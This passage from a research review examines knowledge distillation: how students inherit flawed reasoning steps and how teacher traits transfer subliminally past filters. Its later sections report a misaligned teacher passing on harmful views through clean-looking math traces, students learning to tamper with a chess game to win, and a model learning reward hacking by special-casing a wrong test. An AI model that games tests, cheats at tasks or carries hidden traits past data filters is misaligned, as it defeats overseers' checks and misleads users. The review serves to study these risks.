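The gain of 16.6 points comes entirely from the requests for recommendations, where the weighted student correctly abstained about 50 more times. On the 167 claims, it made about six fewer correct decisions than the unfiltered student. In two of the three runs, it answered "not enough information" to every claim, which is correct for 53% of them. The weighted student lost the ability to recognize supported claims. Neither student ever recognized a refuted claim, so the gate did not cause that failure.

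Part of this loss depends on the decision rule, which allowed a student to label a claim supported or refuted only if it gave that label a probability of at least 0.55. In the two runs that produced no such labels, the highest probabilities were 0.542 and 0.545. A slightly lower threshold would have produced some, though they might have been wrong.

Weighting the responses that passed the gate did not improve accuracy. The hard-filter student, trained on those responses without weights, averaged 66.0%, about the same as the weighted student. A student trained directly on the available labels, without any teacher responses, reached only 58.8%, but it had the best macro-F1, which counts each of the five labels equally. It scored 0.586, compared with 0.530 for the hard-filter student, 0.477 for the weighted one and 0.345 for the unfiltered one.

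Feng also had two people check 20 outputs per student from one training run. The sample included only outputs that judged a claim supported or refuted, or that answered a request. The checkers found unsupported material in 19 of the unfiltered student's outputs and all 20 of the weighted student's. The weighted student judged no claims supported or refuted in that run, so its 20 outputs must all have been recommendations made in answer to requests, while the unfiltered student's sample could also include judgments of claims. Feng calls the audit inconclusive, and it gives no evidence that selecting responses by their decisions improved their reasoning.

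### When filtering pays

Filtering by answer helps most when a wrong answer means the trace doesn't show how to solve the problem, as in Countdown. It helps less with long solutions that contain a single late mistake. The teacher's error rate also limits the benefit. In the data Yang and colleagues collected, GPT-5.1 got 1.6% of one set of science questions wrong, and removing so few traces could hardly change what a student learns.

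Filtering makes more sense when the builders can replace the traces they discard with correct ones for the same problems. If 42% of attempts are correct, as in the *Hint Tuning* data, a correct trace takes 2.4 attempts on average, and hard problems take far more. Sampling can't replace the traces for a problem the teacher never solves. For a small set of hard problems, it may then be better to keep a failed attempt with mostly valid steps, if a step verifier can identify one. Checking steps as well as answers may help more generally, as it did when Khalifa and colleagues filtered training data for verifiers.

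Builders who test a filter on their own data should include a random set of traces the same size as the filtered set and score each type of problem separately. They should also examine the students' reasoning. Apart from Feng's small audit, these comparisons scored students only on their answers, which can be right even when the reasoning is wrong. For example, a student that simplifies 16/64 by striking out the 6s still gets the correct answer, 1/4.

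## Do students reproduce the flawed steps they were trained on?

Training on flawed traces can make a student's answers worse, or it can leave the answers equally good but make the steps before them worse. Suppose two students have learned from traces like B to strike out shared digits. Given 12/24, both strike out the 2s and get 1/4, but the first answers 1/4 and the second answers 1/2. A test that scores only answers would fail the first and pass the second, although both wrote the same false step.

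To tell these cases apart, researchers need a task whose steps they can check as reliably as its answers. Most such tasks are artificial, so much of the evidence comes from flaws that researchers planted.

### Wrong steps before right answers

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) bases its main experiment on CoTemp QA, a set of questions about events that overlap in time. In one example, a passage lists Morus Hasratyan's employers with dates, and the question asks who else employed him while he worked at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966.

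Each training trace had two steps. The classification step named the relation between the two periods, such as "during" or "overlap". The retrieval step quoted the fact that answers the question, here that Hasratyan worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The researchers generated these steps by rule, which guaranteed that the steps were correct. They then made a second set of traces with a wrong relation and a wrong fact. Every trace in both sets ended with the correct answer, so an answer filter would keep them all.

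Students trained on wrong steps also produced wrong steps. On the Hasratyan question, a small Llama model output the wrong relation and cited a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, but its final answer, "History Museum of Armenia", was correct.

The researchers repeated the experiment on MARCO, a set of real search queries with long passages, and bAbI, a set of reading-comprehension exercises. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the last two columns, the first number is for the student trained on correct steps and the second for the student trained on wrong ones.

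| Questions | Student | Answers, trained without steps | Answers, correct steps | Answers, wrong steps | Classification | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 | 47.1; 20.4 | 79.0; 56.9 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 | 39.1; 18.8 | 79.4; 73.6 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 60.0; 21.6 | 81.2; 75.5 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 | 60.4; 6.9 | 40.6; 52.5 |
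| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 | 59.9; 20.0 | 21.4; 43.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 | 60.6; 17.8 | 24.7; 0 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 | 61.7; 3.5 | 24.7; 0 |

Qwen3-1.7B's answer score on CoTemp QA rose 11 points after training on wrong reasoning steps, while the reasoning steps it wrote became much worse. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the student learns the layout of the trace and the correct answer that follows it, and ignores what the steps mean.

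Correct steps gave better answers in only four of the table's seven rows. One of those was for the largest student, but its margin of 2.7 points on 950 questions could be chance. Classification fell by at least 20 points in all seven rows, while retrieval fell in five and rose in the two for MARCO.

Training on wrong steps did little harm to students' answers on CoTemp QA, partly because the task hardly requires written steps. Students trained only on questions and answers did about as well on it as any others.

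The students also varied in how closely they copied the planted errors. CoTemp QA has four relations, so random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time if the relations were equally common. Students trained on wrong steps scored about 20%, which suggests that they mostly learned to write a relation with little regard for the question. On bAbI, their retrieval accuracy was zero, so they never quoted the right facts.

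Bhambri and colleagues also used a chi-squared test to check whether correct steps and correct answers go together in the students trained on wrong steps. The statistic was 0.34 for one model and 2.93 for the other, both below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The researchers conclude that steps and answers are independent. That doesn't follow, because a non-significant result doesn't rule out a link, and a value of 2.93 (a p-value of about 0.09) is compatible with a weak one. The test also covers only students trained on data in which the link between steps and answers was deliberately broken, so it couldn't show that the two are independent in ordinary students.

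### A program that checks every step

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used problems that need many more steps. They took these from iGSM, which generates artificial word problems and records which quantities each answer depends on. In one problem, the solver must find how many organs a salt marsh contains, given facts about its manatees and their organs. A program checks that each step in a trace uses only quantities defined earlier, takes exactly the inputs the problem requires, and calculates correctly. It also checks that the trace ends with the quantity to be found.

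The researchers trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on problems of up to 23. The generator produced the training traces, so there was no teacher model whose habits the students could pick up.

A model trained only on valid traces still produced invalid ones, even when its answers were correct. Invalid traces accompanied 0.5% of its correct answers on problems with 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 operations, and 31.6% at 23, the hardest problems in the test. The model can't have copied these traces from its training data, so a student's flawed steps don't prove that its training data was flawed.

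The 31.6% represents 750 invalid traces, which failed in two ways. In 366 of them, the errors were visible in the trace alone, and the program couldn't parse most of those. The other 384, about 16% of all the correct answers at that level, passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only when compared with the problem. Nearly all of these used the wrong inputs in a step. In the salt marsh problem, for example, a trace might add the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands. Both numbers happen to be 21, so the answer is still right, much as it is when trace B strikes out the 6s.

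Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces. For the swapped set, they gave each problem the trace of an unrelated problem. For the shuffled sets, they scrambled all the tokens in the opening sentences of each trace and left the rest intact. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training traces | All problems up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
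|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| All shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The model trained on swapped traces answered 82% of the familiar problems correctly, though none of its traces were valid. The model trained without traces scored 88%, so the swapped traces evidently contributed nothing, and the model trained on them solved the short problems without their help. On problems beyond the training range, the swapped-trace model's accuracy fell to 16% to 17%, close to the 15% or so that always answering zero would score.

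Light shuffling is stronger evidence that a trace can help without being valid. Shuffling the first 10% of sentences scrambled about 21% of the tokens, because it affected whole sentences. The model learned to write scrambled openings, so none of its traces passed the check, but it answered as accurately as the model trained on valid traces. With 30% shuffled, it still solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for the model without traces. However, the scrambled openings contained the right names and numbers, and the later sentences were intact. The experiment therefore shows that students can tolerate a partly unreadable derivation, but it doesn't show that they can do without a derivation.

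The models also copied flaws that no correctness check would catch. When every training trace calculated all the quantities in the problem, including unnecessary ones, 40% of the model's own traces on problems requiring 15 operations were free of unnecessary steps. Training on traces without unnecessary steps raised that figure to 99.9%, and mixing in just 10% of such traces raised it to 74%.

### Random digits and shuffled steps

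The traces in these experiments are short and rigid. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, instead damaged the long traces of a real teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on various altered versions of 4,618 traces that had correct answers. The table gives the student's average score on four mathematics benchmarks, which was 54.2 before training and 66.3 after training on the unaltered traces.

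| Change to the traces | About a third | About two thirds | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits replaced at random | not tested | 62.0 | 2.7 |
| Steps shuffled | 62.3 | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Steps deleted | 62.3 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Steps replaced with steps from other traces | 63.7 | 52.0 | 44.5 |

The student lost only about four points when Li and colleagues replaced 70% of the digits in its training traces, even though this produced statements like "1+1=3". Shuffling or replacing two thirds of the steps removed most or all of the benefit of training. They conclude that the structure of a trace matters, while the content of its individual steps has little effect.

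A simple calculation suggests a narrower explanation for the digit result. If 70% of digits are replaced with random ones from 0 to 9, the right digit still appears in a given place with probability $0.3+0.7\times 0.1=0.37$, and each wrong digit with probability 0.07. The right digit is still by far the most likely, so a student that learns these probabilities will usually write it. When all the digits are random, the right one is no more likely than the others, and the average score drops to 2.7.

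Unlike random errors, consistent ones can't cancel out in this way. If a teacher always strikes out shared digits, that false step is the most likely continuation wherever two digits match, and the student has no better alternative to learn. The experiment with random digits is therefore weak evidence that students will avoid a teacher's habitual mistakes.

In this study, "structure" also includes some logic. A shuffled trace may use a result before deriving it, and a step borrowed from another trace may refer to a case that doesn't exist. Each borrowed step came from a trace with a correct answer, so a verifier that judged steps one at a time might approve most of them. The students reproduced these flaws. After training on shuffled steps, more than 92% of one student's responses opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", with nothing before it to reconsider.

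In later experiments, content mattered more when the errors were coherent. Chandra and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on mixes of right-answer traces and their deliberately invalid solutions, which used invented formulas and false lemmas. The model scored 12% on MATH-500 before training. After training, it scored 23% with no invalid solutions in the mix, 18% when they made up a quarter of it, 14% at half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when trained only on invalid solutions. But these solutions also had wrong answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of bad steps from that of bad answers.

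Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, separated flawed steps from wrong answers. (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning.) They planted six kinds of error in GSM8K solutions, such as dropping a step or multiplying instead of dividing, and carried each error through to the end. In one version, they put the correct answer back. In another, they kept the correct steps and changed only the answer. They varied the kind of error, its position and the share of damaged traces, which gave 361 training sets, including a clean one.

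After training on clean traces, a 1-billion-parameter student solved 43.6% of the test problems in at least one of two attempts. When every trace was damaged, the average was 13.8%. Traces with wrong steps but right answers did the least harm, and those with right steps but wrong answers did the most, partly because the scoring was based only on answers.

Reinforcement learning on the same problems then brought the average back to about 60% at every level of damage, within half a point of the result for clean traces. Misra and colleagues suggest that checking synthetic traces step by step may be less necessary if reinforcement learning follows. Their results support this for answer accuracy, at least for one small model on easy problems. But they didn't check the steps, so despite the paper's title, we don't know whether the student unlearned its bad reasoning or only learned to answer correctly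 in spite of it. The suggestion also doesn't apply to students that get no reinforcement learning after distillation, such as DeepSeek's.

### A derivation or just useful text?

Researchers disagree about what these results mean. Subbarao Kambhampati, who co-authored both the question-answering and arithmetic studies, and his colleagues have argued against treating such steps as reasoning. On this view, the steps help because they give the model useful text to continue from, whether or not a person would find them true. The opposing view, which motivates step filters, is that the student needs the steps to derive the answer, so a false step should lead to worse answers.

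The experiments fit a position between the two, in which the truth of the written steps matters to the extent that the student needs them to get the answer. Swapped traces and wrong steps did little harm when students answered about as well without any steps. On the longer arithmetic problems, where the steps did help, heavy damage to the traces removed most of the benefit. Even there, not every step has to be true. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports that 79.6% of the erroneous steps in reasoning models' traces have no connection to the final answer, often because they belong to an approach that the model later abandoned.

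The answer to this dispute also determines whether ordinary tests reveal an inherited flaw. If a student needs its steps to reach an answer, a bad rule will lead to wrong answers, which a test will catch. If its answers hardly depend on the steps, it can keep writing false steps without lowering its test score. These hidden errors are harmless to someone who uses only the answers, but they are worse than detectable ones for a doctor checking the grounds for a diagnosis, a pupil learning to simplify fractions, or anyone monitoring a model by reading its traces. They are also bad for builders who use the student as the next teacher, because an answer filter will keep the false steps.

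Readers also can't rely on a trace's clarity to tell whether its steps are correct. Bhambri and colleagues asked 100 people to rate four types of trace, 25 per type. Participants found DeepSeek-R1's traces the hardest to follow, although training on them gave the most accurate answers for most of the student models tested. They rated the short rule-generated steps much more highly. The traces with deliberately wrong steps have exactly the same layout as these, so they would presumably look just as clear to someone who didn't check the facts.

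### Errors the teacher didn't make

All the flaws discussed so far were added deliberately. Evidence from ordinary teachers shows that students' steps can get worse as their answers improve, but it doesn't show that the students copied their teachers' errors.

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B on a DeepSeek teacher's traces for medical exam questions. They sampled 64 answers per test question and scored the most common one. Training raised the student's accuracy from 74.7% to 84.4%. Excluding steps that a judge model marked as uncertain, the share of the student's steps that the judge marked as factually wrong also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%. On the 784 questions where the sampled traces from before and after training both had the right answer, this share rose from 22.1% to 37.5%.

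The judge saw the answer key, which can bias a verifier, but the increase was nearly as large when the researchers withheld it. A clinical expert who reviewed 150 steps without knowing which model wrote them also found more errors after training (40.7%, up from 27.4%).

The teacher's own traces had far fewer errors. The judge found errors in 17.3% of steps and the expert in 2.4%, so copying probably doesn't explain most of the student's errors. A weaker teacher also caused a smaller increase, to 41.1%, although it would probably make more errors for the student to copy. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the student learns to write like an expert without the knowledge to get each claim right. The error rate rose most, from 31.1% to 61.8%, in steps that propose or weigh possible diagnoses. If Jiang and colleagues are right, even a filter that removed every flawed step from the teacher's traces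 wouldn't prevent these errors.

The effect depends on the student and the subject. It was smaller in Qwen3-32B, where the error rate rose from 22.8% to 30.6%. Mistral-7B, which started with much lower accuracy, improved in both its answers and its steps. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions whose answers need only short explanations, the error rate didn't rise.

*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) describes another kind of error that originates in the student. On questions that students could solve before distillation but not after, some reached the right intermediate answer, began an unnecessary recheck and switched to a wrong one. They had learned to recheck their answers but not to do it well, whereas the teachers stayed correct 89% to 95% of the time when given the same partial traces to continue.

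Tracing individual sentences gives a closer view of what comes from the teacher. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, had distilled students answer new questions. They then measured how likely each sentence was under the teacher, the student before training and the student after training. For a sentence $u$ with $n$ tokens $u_1,\dots,u_n$, a model $M$'s score is

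$$P_M(u)=\exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_M(u_k\mid \text{everything before } u_k)\Bigr),$$

which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. If the teacher's score exceeds the original student's by more than a set threshold, the sentence counts as coming from the teacher. If the two scores are close but training changed the student's own score noticeably, it counts as a boosted sentence, meaning one that was already available to the student and that training made more likely.

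Teacher sentences and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the text on average, so students carry their teachers' patterns to new problems. In two students with 7 and 8 billion parameters, teacher sentences were more common in correct responses and boosted sentences in incorrect ones. This suggests that many errors come from the student's own earlier patterns, which training strengthened. But Liu and colleagues compared whole responses and did not check whether individual sentences were true. A sentence's high score under the teacher also doesn't show that the sentence, or anything like it, was in the training data.

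There is therefore little direct evidence that students repeat an ordinary teacher's specific mistakes after filtering. Students copy visible habits, such as stating the answer before deriving it, but none of these experiments compared the false steps in filtered traces with those in the student's later work. A direct test would start with a recurring error that passes the filters, such as a teacher's habit of striking out shared digits. Researchers would train one student on the unchanged traces and another on the same traces with that error corrected. They would then count how often each student makes the error on new problems, including those where the final answer is still right.

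## Can a student pick up teacher traits that no single example shows?

If a teacher habitually strikes out shared digits, a careful reader could find the habit in its traces. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a student can also acquire traits that no trace reveals. The paper appeared as a preprint in July 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026.

### Correct traces from a misaligned teacher

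One of their experiments closely resembles a distillation pipeline with two filters. The researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure code, which is known to make models broadly misaligned. Such models can produce text endorsing extremist politics and the domination of humans by AI, according to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026).

This misaligned model, acting as the teacher, wrote reasoning traces for mathematics problems. Cloud and colleagues kept a trace only if its answer was correct and its reasoning looked aligned. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model from which they had made the teacher. The student became misaligned and gave harmful answers to open-ended questions unrelated to mathematics. Students trained on traces from aligned teachers did not become misaligned, so training on mathematics can't explain the change.

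The second filter looked for signs of misalignment rather than invalid steps, so a strict step filter might have removed more traces. But the effect doesn't depend on bad reasoning, because it also occurs when the training data contains no reasoning. In the best-known version, the teacher is told to love owls and writes only lists of numbers. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students trained on such lists named their teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher without a favorite.

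Askin and colleagues measured the effect in another mathematics experiment. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on harmful advice or critiques about medicine or sport, then used these copies as teachers. Students trained on the teachers' answers to MATH problems gave misaligned responses to 25.6% of questions about medicine and sport, compared with 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers. The 6.7% baseline is not from a student of an aligned teacher, so fine-tuning itself may account for part of the increase. Students trained on the teachers' answers to everyday requests had a rate of 57.6%, even though a judge model had removed misaligned answers from their training data.

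Readable clues that the filters missed are an unlikely explanation for the number experiments, though they remain possible. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suggested in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* that the filters missed something. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers can't match them to traits better than chance. Manual inspection and model classifiers also failed to find the traits reliably.

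### Why imitation moves the whole model

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains part of the effect. If teacher and student start from the same parameters, a single, sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs, on any topic, moves the student toward the teacher. A model's mathematics and opinions depend on the same parameters, so training a student to imitate the teacher's mathematics can also change its opinions.

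We can extend this argument to filtered traces with a short calculation. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting parameters and $\theta_0+\delta$ the teacher's, with $\delta$ small. For a trace $y$ on problem $x$, define

$$h(y)=\delta\cdot\nabla\log p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)\;\approx\;\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)},$$

which measures how much more likely the teacher is than the original model to write that trace. Now train one student on the teacher's traces and a control student on the original model's traces, with the same filter applied to both. After one small step of size $\eta$, the average difference between them satisfies

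$$\delta\cdot(\theta_{\text{student}}-\theta_{\text{control}})\;\approx\;\eta\,\mathrm{Var}_K(h),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_K(h)$ is the variance of $h$ over the traces that the filter keeps. A variance is never negative, so the teacher's traces never push the student away from the teacher relative to the control. The push disappears only if the teacher's earlier training changed the probability of every kept trace by the same factor. A filter for correct answers or valid steps has no reason to produce such a set.

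The calculation covers only one small step of fine-tuning, which in practice takes many. Moving toward the teacher's parameters also doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will appear in the student's behavior.

In a later paper, *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues looked for the part of the data that carries the trait. They compared what teachers with different biases would write at each position in a text and found that the teachers diverged on about 5% to 18% of tokens. Students usually acquired their teacher's bias when trained only on these divergence tokens, but acquired little or none of it when trained only on the rest.

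A steering vector is a fixed set of values that shifts a model's behavior when added to its internal activations. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers the teacher writes. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the data prevented nearly all of the transfer.

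This account also helps predict which traits will transfer. Vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not change the original model's stated favorite animal, and students did not pick up those preferences either.

### Why checking each trace doesn't help

Suppose the sound solution to 16/64 can be worded equally well as "divide both numbers by 16" or "divide top and bottom by 16". The original model uses the first wording 50% of the time, and the misaligned teacher uses it 53% of the time. A filter that judges traces by their quality has to accept both wordings, and a single trace gives almost no evidence of which model wrote it. But across 10,000 traces, chance would shift the share by only about half a percentage point, so a three-point difference is unmistakable. Training adds up the loss over all the traces, so it can pick up a pattern that no individual trace shows.

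Builders could in principle leave the divergence tokens out of the loss. But finding these tokens requires comparison models with other biases, and builders may not know which bias to look for.

Selection can create a preference even without a biased teacher. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026), a preliminary note, reports changing models' stated favorite animals by choosing which uniformly random numbers counted toward the loss. Long and Paulo chose the numbers for their predicted effect on that preference, which an ordinary answer filter doesn't do. But the result shows that a set of harmless examples can carry information through which examples are left out.

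Checking the text protects even less when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token. Askin and colleagues trained students this way on the reference solutions from MATH, which the misaligned teachers had not written. The students still gave misaligned responses 21.8% of the time, compared with 28.0% when the teachers wrote the text.

They also tested on-policy distillation, where the teacher only scores text that the student writes. Before each training update, a judge model removed the outputs it labeled misaligned, about 15% to 20% of the total. After three passes over the prompts, the student was as misaligned as it was without the filter.

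Testing the whole dataset is more likely to reveal the trait than checking examples one at a time. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) built teachers by adding a known steering vector to a model, had them write numbers, and trained a single new vector to predict those numbers. The new vector closely resembled the original, and adding it to the model produced text that let another model describe the hidden bias. This is a favorable case because the teacher's bias was itself a single vector.

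*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a narrower defense that combines models trained on several datasets for the same task, so that a trait carried by a minority of the datasets doesn't show in the output. A model trained on one of those datasets can still learn the trait.

### When the effect weakens or disappears

Trait transfer depends most on the teacher and student sharing a base model. Cloud and colleagues found that numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed on its preferences to a GPT-4.1 nano student but not to one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. Blank and colleagues explain that models represent concepts differently, so a pattern that one model's vector leaves in its numbers has little effect on another model.

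This condition excludes much ordinary distillation. DeepSeek's students, for example, started from Qwen and Llama models, not from the base model of R1. The condition can still hold in self-training methods such as STaR, or when a company uses one version of a model to train the next.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found weak transfer even between different base models. They also review phantom transfer, a related effect in which a teacher's answers to ordinary instructions pass its preferences on to other models. People and model judges can often find faint traces of the preference in these answers, so the cause may be readable content that the filters missed.

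In experiments by Schrodi and colleagues, mixing data from Qwen and Gemma teachers with the same bias mostly suppressed the effect, as did paraphrasing the prompts. But a biased teacher can still pass on its bias when it paraphrases other people's text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had teachers biased toward particular animals reword sentences, and kept only the versions that a judge rated as faithful. Students of a teacher biased toward dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher, and 18.1 points more often when the sentences insulted dolphins. Only two of the five animals showed a strong effect, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant.

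The training method also matters, though researchers have disagreed about how much. Many of these experiments use LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The adapter's rank controls how many are added. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the parameters. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves 97.9% of the time when tested with the system prompt used in its training, but 13.0% with no system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%.

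Feng and colleagues corrected part of this account. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank. With 25,800 number sequences, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats as its favorite 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. But full fine-tuning also transferred the preference when the researchers used far more data, and Morgulis and Hewitt obtained transfer under full fine-tuning with their steered teachers. So the effect is not just an artifact of LoRA, although it could easily go undetected in a small experiment with full fine-tuning. Large distillation sets may carry a greater risk of transfer than small ones, but these experiments varied the amount of number data, not the amount of filtered reasoning.

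### More complex traits

Cloud and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that favorite animals are simple traits. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested harder ones in *Beyond Owls*. They trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, and removed anything about counting or spelling. A student trained on these answers counted correctly 59.8% of the time, up from 27.3% for the original model. With a different LoRA setting, the student reached 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%.

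No instruction tested raised the original model above 29.8%, and the best steering vector reached only 48.8%. The vector also failed on counts higher than those in its training data, while the student still got 11.1% of them right. So a single steering vector doesn't seem to explain everything that transfers. A student from another model family, Nemotron, gained nothing from the same data.

The same researchers steered a teacher to cheat at a chess game that a model can win only by tampering with it. Students trained on the teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for the control students. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities as well as the numbers it wrote. Dubiński and colleagues describe their results as evidence that such transfer is possible, not as an estimate of how often it happens in commercial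 training.

All these teachers had artificially induced traits. Evidence from more realistic training is limited, but Askin and colleagues cite work on models that learned to cheat during a company's reinforcement learning. In that work, removing the cheating episodes did not remove the later misalignment. Someone could also use subliminal learning to plant a trait deliberately. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for *Nature*, said in the Live Science article *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* that accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies.

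### Honest code after reasoning about cheating

Training on good outcomes can also strengthen bad behavior when the reasoning contains visible clues. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, a 2025 Alignment Forum post, describes an experiment on reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in a test or reward instead of doing the task properly. GPT-4o-mini received programming problems, each with one wrong test case. To pass every test, it had to write a special case for the wrong one.

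The researchers first added an instruction to pass the tests even if that took a special case, and with it the model hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten responses per problem, kept only the honest solutions, and checked the resulting dataset of 146 examples by hand, catching two or three hacks that the judge model had missed. They then trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the instruction that had encouraged hacking.

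The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the instruction in the training prompts, hacking fell. The problem resembles answer-conditioned generation because in both cases something in the teacher's prompt shapes the reasoning but is missing from the student's prompt.

Some of that influence is readable in these traces, though. Half of them mentioned test cases, and in 32% the model said it intended to pass the tests. In one, the model wrote that it "could build a simple conditional structure to work around the incorrect expectations", then wrote correct code. A step filter would probably keep this trace, because it contains no false statement and the model doesn't carry out the idea. A filter that looked for reasoning about cheating could remove it.

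The researchers tested whether the effect was purely subliminal by training other OpenAI models on the same examples. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had started with high rates. In every model, however, it ended higher than when the training prompts included the instruction. This suggests that the readable reasoning caused part of the effect. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the examples, so subliminal learning may also have contributed. Training on the code without the reasoning would help separate the two causes.
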